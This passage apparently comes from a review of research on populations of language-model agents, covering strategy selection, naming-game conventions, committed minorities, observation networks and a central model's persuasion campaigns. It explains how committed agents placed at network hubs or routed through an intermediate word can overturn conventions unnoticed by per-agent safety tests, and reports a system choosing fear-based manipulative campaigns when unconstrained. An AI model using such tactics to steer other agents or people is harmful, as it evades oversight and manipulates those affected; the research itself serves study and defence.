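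The simulated users can see what others earned and can switch without penalty. Willis and colleagues note that brand loyalty and switching costs could weaken the pressure. A user might also follow a popular choice without knowing how well it pays, as many people did in the laboratory experiments described earlier.

The results don't show how quickly this would happen. In the February version, one combination took over the large public goods groups after an average of 14 generations, but a generation could be a week or several years. The games are also simple. Most have only two or three possible actions, and the agents can't negotiate. Rules against exploitation, or contracts between users, could change the payoffs completely.

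### Defaults, payoffs and access

Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could build some concern for collective welfare into their models, through training or default instructions. But their simulations show that users would leave a restrained model if an unrestrained one earned higher payoffs, so such a default would probably have to apply to every major provider. Its wording would also need testing. In the fisheries game, when prompted with the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial".

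**Payoffs.** A platform could reward cooperation directly. In the public goods game with random groups drawn from a large population, constant cooperators earn more than constant defectors once the reward exceeds 0.5 per contribution in groups of four, or 0.97 in groups of 64. The platform would not have to tell the agents about the reward, because it works through users switching to the agents that perform best.

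Pilgrim and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differently worded instructions and had them solve arithmetic problems. Every answer earned 100 credits, right or wrong. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded versions of the most profitable agents' instructions. In one market, agents lost 500 credits for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents paid 1 credit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

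In the second market, an average agent at the start wrote about 310 tokens per problem, so it lost 210 credits each round and would have used up its 1,000 starting credits by the fifth round. The agents that survived left out the working they needed to get the answer right, although nobody rewarded wrong answers. One surviving instruction began "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rule and got no feedback.

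A platform can also decide which agents take part and how they meet. Judging by Willis and colleagues' results, splitting a large group into groups of four might help a great deal if the task allows it. The effect of banning a model is harder to predict, because Huynh and colleagues found that removing one candidate could change which of the others won. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that designers could add to such systems.

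The platform might also change which successes users copy. Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Huynh and colleagues, evolved instructions for language models in two ways. Selection among individual agents led to defection, but selection among whole groups kept the instructions cooperative. A platform that publishes a ranking of its best-paid agents encourages selection among individuals. Ranking teams by their total earnings would bring it closer to selection among groups.

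## Small committed groups that overturn a convention

In the games of the previous section, a strategy spread because it earned more than its rivals. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, are coordination games in which no option is better in itself, so agents decide what to do from what their partners have done. A small group that sticks to a different option can change what others expect without paying anyone.

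### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, a coordination game in which randomly paired agents each say a word for the same object. Both agents gain if the words match and lose if the words differ. Each agent uses its memory of recent rounds to guess what its next partner will say. Agents see only their own interactions, and nobody rewards them for agreement across the whole population.

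In the classic mathematical version of the Naming Game, which *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) summarises, every agent keeps a list of words. The speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list.

Suppose Ann knows only "blip" and Bo knows "blip" and "zorg". If Ann speaks, she says "blip", and Bo forgets "zorg". If Bo speaks and says "zorg", Ann adds it to her list. At first, the lists grow as words spread. But a slightly more common word matches more often, and each match removes all other words from both agents' lists, so eventually all the agents keep only one word. For N agents, the number of interactions this takes grows as N^(3/2). A population 100 times as large needs 1,000 times as many interactions,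 or ten times as many per agent.

### About a quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each interaction, two people saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. The two then saw each other's answers and moved on to new, anonymous partners.

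Every group soon agreed on a name. Players working for the researchers then all began to enter a different name and kept entering it until the end.

| Committed players | Groups | Other players using the new name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (21% at most) | 5 | 6% on average |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | 72% to 100% |

In one case, a single extra committed player made the difference between failure and success. Ten groups are too few to locate the tipping point exactly, but the results rule out some earlier estimates, which ranged from 10% in simulations of language to nearly 40% in studies of women in leadership. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect 25% to hold everywhere.

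Their model shows what the figure depends on. An agent remembers the last 12 words it heard and says whichever was most common. Let C be the committed share of the population and x the share of all spoken words that are the new one. Then x settles where

$$x = C + (1-C)\,f(x)$$

and f(x) is the chance that the new word makes up most of 12 words heard, with a coin toss for ties. If C is 20%, an ordinary agent hears the new word two or three times in 12. It rarely hears a majority by chance, so fewer than 2% of ordinary agents use the new word at any time. If C is 25%, such chance majorities are common enough to sustain more of them. The new word gains ground slowly, then quickly, until everyone uses it. Solving the equation gives a tipping point of 24.2%, the same as in the simulations by Centola and colleagues.

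In this model, a convention is harder to overturn when agents have longer memories. Agents who remember 100 words can resist a committed group of almost 40% of the population, because long runs of unlucky encounters are rare. If they remember only four words, a group of somewhat more than 10% can overturn the convention.

### Language models choose a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the people with language models. Each population had 24 copies of the same model: Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (the 70-billion-parameter versions), or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents chose from ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch.

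Before each choice, an agent received a prompt with the rules, a record of its last five interactions and its score over them. It then had to choose a letter for "Player 1" from a randomly ordered list. The prompt did not mention a population, so nothing in it indicated that the agent's partner kept changing.

All four models still produced population-wide conventions. Three did so within about 15 rounds of many pairings each, while Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 agents also settled on a convention in populations of 200, and when they had all 26 letters to choose from.

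With the full alphabet, populations always settled on A, which Llama 3 agents strongly preferred from their first move. In the ten-letter game, which left A out, Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but their populations still settled on some letters much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. To trace its origin, they cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, and ran 40 populations of each model.

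| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the preferences in the middle column is statistically significant. The evidence of collective bias is very strong for the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

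### How the bias arises

Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 through its first three choices between two letters. On the first, it chose each letter equally often. On the second, it had one past interaction to go on. After a match it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. This rule treats the two letters almost alike, so the agent still chose M about half the time (48.7%) on its second choice.

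By the third choice, M had risen to 56.3%. The next table shows an agent's eight most likely histories by then. "Q/M" means that the agent said Q and its partner said M. Each row pairs a history with its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. An unbiased agent would average 50% in every row.

| History | Chance of M next | Mirror image | Chance of M next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q/M, then M/Q | 54.9% | M/Q, then Q/M | 84.8% | 69.9% |
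| Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | M/M, then M/Q | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| Q/M, then M/M | 100% | M/Q, then Q/Q | 0.4% | 50.2% |

Nearly four-fifths of the bias comes from the agents in the first row. They failed, switched to their partner's letter, and then failed again because the next partner was using the letter they had just given up. Their record gives them no good reason to choose one letter over the other, and in this situation Llama 3.1 chooses M more often. Asking a single agent for its first choice would not reveal this tendency, because it appears only after two failures.

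A small lean toward M is enough to tip the group, because agents who say M then match more often and keep saying it, while agents who say Q mismatch more often and switch. The bias doesn't seem to come from training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, since a version without that training also developed a bias.

### From one agent in 48 to two-thirds

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable the conventions were. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter and added committed agents that always said the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made the rest switch.

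| Model | Population | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In three of the four models, the letter that usually wins from a fresh start is also harder to overturn. For Claude, which showed the weakest evidence of bias, overturning either letter took five committed agents. A committed group of 67% is a majority.

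Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, and the memory table suggests why. After two matches on Q, an agent still chose M 1.1% of the time, about ten times as often as it chose Q after two matches on M. Choosing M when the other agent chooses Q causes a mismatch, and an agent that had just matched on Q and then met an M nearly always switched to M, so these occasional choices can lead a population to abandon Q.

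The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and each of their results comes from three runs. For the other models, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. This could matter most for Llama 2, the slowest model to form a convention.

Later work suggests that the critical mass measured in people is a poor guide to language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a critical mass for seven. None of the seven estimates fell between 21% and 25%, the range from the experiment with people.

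### Do the models simply recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing research from their training data.

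In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models treated the game as having a single partner. Repeating the first successful word works well with one partner, but if every agent in a population did so rigidly, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. Textbook knowledge also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 would abandon a working convention on Q, or why a few committed agents can overturn a convention.

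The reply is convincing about collective bias and tipping points but less convincing about convergence, because a model that has read about coordination games may well coordinate faster. For someone running a population of agents, where the behaviour came from matters less than whether it will recur. The objection is more serious for researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people.

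### Why larger populations are more predictable

A population of 24 is small compared with many real deployments, but running a language model for every choice in a much larger one would be very expensive. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. They then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities. In tests, the simulations closely matched populations of real models.

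They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- **It amplified them.** Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations chose it even more reliably.
- **It created them.** GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
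- **It reversed them.** Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

One agent's preference can be a poor predictor of what a population will choose. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his". These preferences come from a word-matching game with no context, so they are weak evidence of a model's attitudes.

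Larger populations were more predictable for every model and word pair. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" are typical:

| Agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

To see how size can have this effect, suppose every agent independently leans towards M with probability 56.3%, the figure from the memory table. M then has a majority in 59% of groups of three, 90% of groups of 101 and practically all groups of 1,001. A few early coincidences can put either word ahead in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, so the slight lean towards M determines the result.

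Above a certain size, every population that settled chose the same word. That size depended heavily on the model and the words. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while QwQ with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

The theory behind this treats the population as so large that chance plays no part. It works as follows:

1. Sort the agents by memory, and let x_k be the share with memory k.
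2. From the stored probabilities, work out P_k(i, j), the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j.
3. Follow the shares over time. Each falls as agents leave that memory behind and rises as others arrive at it:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i\,x_j\,P_k(i,j)$$

4. Find the states in which no share changes, such as everyone remembering only "her", and check whether the population returns to that state after a small disturbance.

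All populations start with empty memories, so without chance they would always settle on the same stable convention. In a small population, chance sometimes leads the agents to settle on the other one.

Flint and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and words, either only the usual winner is stable or both words are. When both are stable, a population that had settled on the losing word could keep using it, but a large population starting from scratch never settles on it. For Llama, neither "less" nor "more" is stable, so large populations keep using both. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) asks when such a result should be called a norm, given that the same convention can depend on chance in a small population and be predetermined in a large one.

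### Stubborn agents at the hubs

The experiments described so far paired agents at random from the whole population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put 10,000 agents on networks, using the stored probabilities from the group-size study. They measured how the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on where those agents sat in the network. The table gives medians over four models and eleven word pairs, in both directions.

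| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At the least connected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven number of neighbours | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even number of neighbours | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the very uneven network, the best-connected agents averaged about 55 neighbours and the least connected about four, so a committed hub took part in more than twelve times as many interactions as one of the least connected agents. Fixed cooperators placed at hubs, as described earlier, also had to earn enough for others to copy them. But a committed hub's earnings make no difference here, because its partners respond only to the word it says.

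For most models, a smaller committed group could overturn a convention on a network than under random pairing. Randomly placed committed agents had to make up 28.8% of a typical Phi-4 population to overturn the stronger word under random pairing, but only 12.8% on a network where each agent had four neighbours. Llama was an exception, with the share rising from 23.7% to 30.7%.

A network can also change which convention a population adopts. GPT-4o populations nearly always chose "tall" over "short" under random pairing, but "short" nearly always won when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" under random pairing but always did with four fixed neighbours. The effect vanished when agents had the same number of neighbours but met different ones each time, so it depends on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

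### Tipping in stages

When there are more than two options, a convention can be easy to replace with one alternative and hard to replace with another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of agents could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

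An attacker may therefore do better by going through a third word. Suppose replacing A with B takes a committed group of 60% of the population, but replacing A with C takes 20% and replacing C with B takes 30%. A group of 30% can promote C until everyone uses it, then switch to B. Flint and colleagues found such routes for all four models they tested, including some to words that no committed group could establish directly. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word required less commitment in total than the direct route.

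Sometimes making a third word available was enough, even without promoting it. In many cases the committed agents could stop early because the population would finish the switch without them. But when three words were available, stopping too early left the population using the unwanted third word in 3% to 13% of cases.

### Setting a norm, or protecting one

An operator who controls a population from the start can easily set a convention by filling the agents' memories with successful uses of the chosen option, as the researchers did before each tipping experiment. Unlike the rewards for coordination described earlier, this costs nothing per agent. If the option is stable, the population should keep it, even if the agents would never have reached it on their own. If it is unstable, like Q for Llama 3.1, the population will drift away from it. The operator should therefore first check that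 the convention survives at the population size and on the network it plans to use.

The operator can change an existing convention by placing committed agents at the hubs and keeping them there until the switch is complete. Anyone else who can place agents there can do the same. These agents only need to repeat one choice, not hack or deceive the others, so a safety test of each agent alone would probably find nothing wrong.

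Adding committed agents that support the existing convention does little to protect it in the model of Centola and colleagues. If 10% of the population always uses the old word, the adjusted equation gives a tipping point of about 25.5%, up from 24.2%. The outcome is decided while almost everyone still uses the old word, when these agents behave much like the rest. Limits on how many agents one party can run, and on who can occupy the hubs, look more promising. Longer memories would also help in Centola's model, but the studies of language models have not tested whether they raise the critical mass.

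All these figures come from choices between equally good options. Real conventions often differ in value, which can matter more than the size of the committed group. In a further simulation by Centola and colleagues, agents who got twice as much from the new option switched when less than 10% of the population was committed to it. If agents can save time by skipping a safety practice, that practice would be easier to overturn than an arbitrary word. The committed agents were also anonymous, whereas agents in a real system might recognise a stubborn partner and learn to ignore it.

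The four models in the 2025 study date from 2023 and 2024, and the later work on group size and networks uses models only slightly newer. Critical masses varied so much even among these models that an operator can't assume any particular figure for a current one, but the operator can measure it. For two options and a memory of five interactions, this requires the model's choice probabilities for 1,365 short prompts. The operator can then use those probabilities to simulate a population of any size on its own network.

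## Changing what agents see of one another

An operator can change what agents see by adding committed agents to the population or, without adding or paying anyone, by choosing which agents may observe which. Designers of groups of AI agents often already have this second option, because they decide what goes into each agent's prompt. Ilami and Heydari tested it on language models without changing the payoffs.

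### Ten agents and up to 90 links

In each run, ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, played one game together for 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw its own history and one fact about the group's last round, such as the total contributed. After the first round, a manager could add observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The agents could not send messages.

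In the first three of the six games, the choice that attracts an individual also broadly serves the group. In the last three, which Ilami and Heydari call misaligned, the attractive choice harms the group.

| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Bandit | Take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option that turns out to be worth 24 to anyone |
| Sum-guessing | Guess a number from 0 to 50, so that all ten guesses add up to a hidden target |
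| Stag hunt | Hare pays 12; stag pays 20 if all ten agents choose it, otherwise nothing |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 20 tokens to a pool, which grows fivefold and is shared equally |
| Threshold public goods | Contribute 0 to 20 tokens; once the running total reaches 800, the group receives 400 in every remaining round |
| El Farol | Going to a bar pays 10 if fewer than seven agents go, otherwise −2; staying home pays 1 |

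In the first experiment, the manager added between 0 and 90 links at random. With 90 links, every agent observed every other. In the second, it arranged 40 links in four shapes. Each combination of game and network ran 12 times. Including a smaller experiment on timing, there were 1,080 runs.

### The imitation equation

Ilami and Heydari use a simple equation to reason about what the links do. For a single agent i, it is

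$$a_i^{t+1} = \eta\,\theta^* + (1-\eta-\kappa)\,a_i^t + \kappa\,\bar{a}_i^t$$

- **a** is the agent's action in round t, such as its guess or its contribution.
- **θ\*** is the action that the game's feedback points towards, and **η** is how strongly the agent follows that feedback.
- **ā** is the average action of the agents that i observes, and **κ** is how strongly i imitates them.
- The remaining weight, **1 − η − κ**, is the agent's tendency to repeat itself.

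Suppose an agent guesses 20, the feedback points towards 30, and the agents it observes guess 10 on average. With η = 0.2 and κ = 0.3, its next guess is 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 19. If it observed nobody and put the weight κ on its own last guess instead, its next guess would be 22. Observing others moves the agent away from the right answer here, but it would help if their average guess were closer to that answer than the agent's own.

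Agents responded to what they saw. In the logs of the public goods game, an agent's next contribution was about 0.38 tokens higher when the agents it observed had contributed one token more on average. The contributions of agents it could not observe made almost no difference.

### When more observation helped

The table shows the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In sum-guessing, the score is minus the distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better.

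| Game | No links | 25 links | 70 links | 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1,823 | 1,976 | 2,014 | 2,031 |
| Sum-guessing | −8,640 | −7,545 | −6,239 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 1,857 | 2,411 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,735 | 6,204 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 3,482 | 3,572 | 2,793 |
| El Farol | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 |

More observation raised welfare in the first two games, made no significant difference in the stag hunt, and lowered welfare in the other three. In the public goods game, welfare was highest with no links. The scores correspond to an average contribution of about 13 out of 20 tokens without links and about 6 with all 90 links.

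In El Farol, the agents did badly throughout. If exactly six had gone to the bar every round, the group would have scored 821. With full observation it scored 125, slightly less than the 128 it would have scored if everyone had always stayed at home. Agents tended to do the opposite of what they saw others do, which is sensible for one agent but useless if everyone avoids the same crowd at the same time.

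The threshold game is harder to interpret. Ilami and Heydari attribute its decline mainly to free-riding that spreads from agent to agent. But further contributions help nobody once the group has reached the threshold, so the low score could also mean that agents kept copying one another's contributions past that point.

The general pattern rests on only six games. If the direction of the effect did not depend on the type of game, the three aligned games would still rank above the three misaligned ones 1 time in 20. That is the lowest probability possible with three games on each side, and the result depends on counting the threshold game as misaligned, though Ilami and Heydari describe it as a hybrid of a dilemma and a coordination problem.

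### What imitation alone can't explain

The imitation equation does not predict the decline in the public goods game. Suppose one agent contributes 20 tokens, another contributes nothing, and each observes the other. With κ = 0.3 and no other influence, their contributions move to 14 and 6. The gap shrinks, but the total is still 20 tokens.

The same holds in any network where all agents are observed equally, as they are with 90 links. Imitation brings the agents' contributions closer together without changing the average. Welfare in this game depends only on the total contribution, so the equation predicts the same welfare with full observation as with none.

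Something else must have pulled contributions down. Agents may react more strongly to neighbours who give less than they do than to neighbours who give more. The analysis of the logs can't show whether they do, because it fits a single response for both cases. If they do, an operator might get better results by hiding the lowest contributors than by removing links at random.

### Two tight groups and a bridge

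In the second experiment, the manager always used 40 links, or 20 pairs of agents who observed each other. A few agents had many links in the hub network, while every agent had four in the regular network. The expander network mixed the whole group well, and the barbell network consisted of two tightly connected groups joined by a bridge.

| Network | Public goods | Threshold public goods | El Farol |
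|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Regular | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Expander | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Barbell | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The shape of the network had no significant effect in sum-guessing or the stag hunt, and it changed welfare by less than 2% in the bandit game. But in all three misaligned games, welfare was lowest on the barbell network. It was 13% lower than on the best network in the threshold game, 30% lower in the public goods game and 33% lower in El Farol.

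However, only the public goods result is clearly due to the barbell itself. In the threshold game, the barbell scored 25 points below the regular network, and each average has a standard error of about 130. In El Farol, the gap was 14 points, with standard errors of about 10. The losses in these two games are large partly because the hub network did well.

In the public goods game, agents contributed about 12 tokens each on the regular network and 7 on the barbell. Forty links arranged as a barbell lowered contributions as much as 70 random links did.

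### Why the clusters did not protect cooperation

This seems to reverse the classic result that clusters protect cooperators, who earn more when their neighbours also cooperate. Ilami and Heydari attribute the difference to how agents choose their actions. Agents in the classic models copy high earners, whereas agents in their model copy whatever is common around them, so a tight group entrenches free-riding once it takes hold.

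The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because hiding payoffs left the agents no way to copy success.

The design also removed the other half of the classic mechanism, in which clustered cooperators keep the benefits of cooperation to themselves. All ten agents shared one pool however the manager arranged the links, so agents clustered on the observation network still shared those benefits with everyone else.

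For example, suppose five agents in one group contribute 20 tokens each and five in the other contribute nothing. The next table compares the actual game with a version in which each group has its own pool. In both, an agent gets back half of each token it contributes.

| | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all ten agents | 50 | 70 |
| A separate pool for each group | 50 | 20 |

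With one pool, free-riders earn more than contributors, so showing payoffs to agents who copy success would probably reduce cooperation. Separate pools would give the same agents a reason to copy the contributors. The classic theory therefore gives no reason to expect the barbell to protect cooperation in this experiment, even among agents who copy high earners.

Ilami and Heydari add that the single bridge cuts each group off from information about the whole population, which would otherwise average out the harm. But every agent learned the size of the pool after each round, whatever its links, so agents in the barbell gave less even though they knew how much the whole population was contributing.

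The experiment also can't show which feature of the barbell network caused the damage. Of the four networks, the barbell had the most clearly separated communities, the most links among an agent's contacts, and the slowest spread of behaviour from one side to the other. Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these features with four networks of ten agents.

The results still support the narrower finding that agents running on this model contributed less to a common pool when they mostly observed the members of a small, closed group. Researchers could test the explanation by running the same networks with shared and separate pools, and with payoffs shown and hidden. If it is right, the barbell should protect cooperation only when agents have separate pools and can see who is earning more.

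### Other models, other answers

All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. A very similar comparison with three larger models had the opposite result. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups saw only the average contribution, while others saw each member's contribution.

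In the reference case of the statistical model, agents who saw only the average reduced their contributions by about 3 percentage points of their wealth per round. Showing individual contributions offset this decline almost exactly. Each condition had only three runs, but the effect is very different from the collapse that Ilami and Heydari observed.

One possible reason is that agents who see everyone's contributions can work out that everyone sees theirs. Hu and colleagues suggest that this creates social pressure. Ilami and Heydari told agents in the prompt whom they could observe, but not who could observe them. The games also differed in other ways, including how much of each contribution an agent got back, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

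More recent models also differ in how they respond to information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them in simulated markets. The study told agents how much the other side valued each good, which is a different kind of information from past actions. In one game, two copies of the same model traded two types of goods. When the agents learned each other's exact values instead of just a ranking, the pair's total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5.

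GPT-6 Sol used the extra detail to make more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total, while Claude Sonnet 5 used it to find better trades. GPT-5.1 did worse with exact values when there were two types of goods, but much better when there were ten and good trades were harder to find.

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) also found that disclosure had mixed effects in public goods games with two current models, but disclosure mostly lowered group earnings when one member always free-rode.

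An operator therefore can't tell from the type of game alone whether more observation will help. It can find out with a small test, running its own agents first with no links and then with every agent linked to every other. At the scale of Ilami and Heydari's experiment, 12 runs of each setup would take 4,800 model calls.

The operator could also change the links during a run. Ilami and Heydari concentrated the same amount of observation either early or late, but no difference between the two schedules remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A manager that reacts to events may do better. In *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), a manager trained by reinforcement learning kept adjusting how much each language-model agent could see of the others' behaviour, and cooperation was higher than under several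 fixed policies.

### Publicising successful groups

An operator can also let agents see one another's results instead of actions. The experiments with evolved instructions suggest that ranking whole groups is safer than ranking individuals in a social dilemma.

*When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) models agents that each belong to several groups and play a public goods game in each group. To update, an agent first picks one of its groups and then copies a member of that group. Success can influence the choice of group, the choice of member, or both.

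Suppose an agent belongs to two groups of four. Contributing costs 1, and the pool doubles.

| | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with three contributors | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Group with one contributor | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that looks for the more successful group picks the first group. If it then copies a random member, it has a 75% chance of copying a contributor. If it looks for the most successful member instead, it copies the free-rider.

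Under weak selection, Wang and colleagues derive how much the pool has to grow before more than half the agents cooperate in the long run. Their approximation gives these results for a large population in which every agent belongs to six groups of four:

| Where success influences copying | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| Choice of member only | 4.00 |
| Choice of group and member | 3.64 |
| Choice of group only | 2.67 |

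As before, a multiplier of 4 removes the dilemma. Comparing only group success lowers the requirement by a third, but most of that benefit disappears if agents also compare individuals. The ranking was the same on all 24 networks that Wang and colleagues built from real data, such as email exchanges and scientific collaborations.

They suggest that institutions and platforms could encourage cooperation by making successful groups more visible. Their model implies that a platform should also stop drawing attention to successful individuals, because adding a ranking of groups to a ranking of individuals would achieve much less than replacing it. The method also needs several groups that share some members. It could not have helped the ten agents who shared one pool, because they had no other group to compare themselves with.

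The mathematics is solid within its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of publicity. Their agents either follow a given copying rule or adopt one from whoever they copy, so the model does not show that people or language models would start to copy successful groups because a platform had advertised those groups.

In a small test, Wang and colleagues asked six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to choose between pairs of copying rules. On average, the models preferred to consider both group and individual success. They least liked the rule based only on group success, although it is best for cooperation.

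This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the models stated a preference without playing a game or copying anyone. Each model made 300 choices in each context, but at a setting that makes it answer the same question nearly the same way every time, so the number of independent answers is much smaller than 300.

### Messages from a central language model

The most direct way to change what agents see is to write to them. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes a simulation in which a central language model tries to persuade a population to cooperate. Every ten steps, the model, Llama 3.3 70B, received a summary of the population and proposed a campaign, including its theme, intensity and targets.

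The 80 agents on the receiving end were not language models. Each followed a formula for its chance of cooperating:

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-0.25\,+\,2.1p\,+\,0.85\,es)}}$$

Here p is the agent's natural disposition to cooperate, e is its accumulated exposure to messages, and s is how susceptible it is to them. An agent with the average disposition of 0.42 cooperates 65% of the time without messages. If e × s rises to 1, it cooperates 81% of the time.

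de Curtò and de Zarzà compared three ways of choosing a campaign. The combined score multiplies cooperation by autonomy, fairness and a measure of honesty that they call epistemic integrity.

| How the system chose | Cooperation | Autonomy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective campaign, without limits | 87% | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Most intense campaign allowed by fixed rules | 80% | 0.960 | 0.733 |
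| Fixed rules, a preference for milder campaigns, and weaker exposure | 77% | 0.985 | 0.741 |

The rules banned fear, misleading or exaggerated claims, and very intense campaigns. Without these rules, the system chose a fear-based campaign every time and aimed it at the hubs. de Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that high cooperation is not a success in itself if the operator gets it by manipulating people.

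That concern is reasonable, but the conflict is built into the simulation. Autonomy is defined as 1 minus 0.18 times the population's average of es, the same quantity that raises cooperation in the formula above. Any campaign that works by exposing agents to more messages must therefore reduce autonomy.

The researchers added the manipulative, fear-based campaigns to test the rules. The language model's own proposals consistently used moral themes and factual claims. A separate selection step picked the manipulative options because they were expected to produce the most cooperation. The study shows what happens when a system maximises cooperation and manipulative options are available, but not that a language model would invent them.

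The ranking also depends on how much weight cooperation gets. If the score squared cooperation, the fixed rules alone would come first. Even with the original score, the third method scored only slightly higher than the second, and their ranges of uncertainty overlapped when the researchers repeated the simulation with five random seeds.

Observation links can raise the same conflict without any false statements. Suppose nine agents contribute 5 tokens each and one contributes 20. If everyone observes everyone, imitation leaves the average at 6.5. If the operator lets the nine observe only the generous agent, the imitation equation with κ = 0.3 and no other influence raises their contributions to 9.5 each. What they see is accurate but misleads them about what the others are doing. The operator could reduce the deception by telling agents how it chose whom they observe, though the effect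 might then be weaker.
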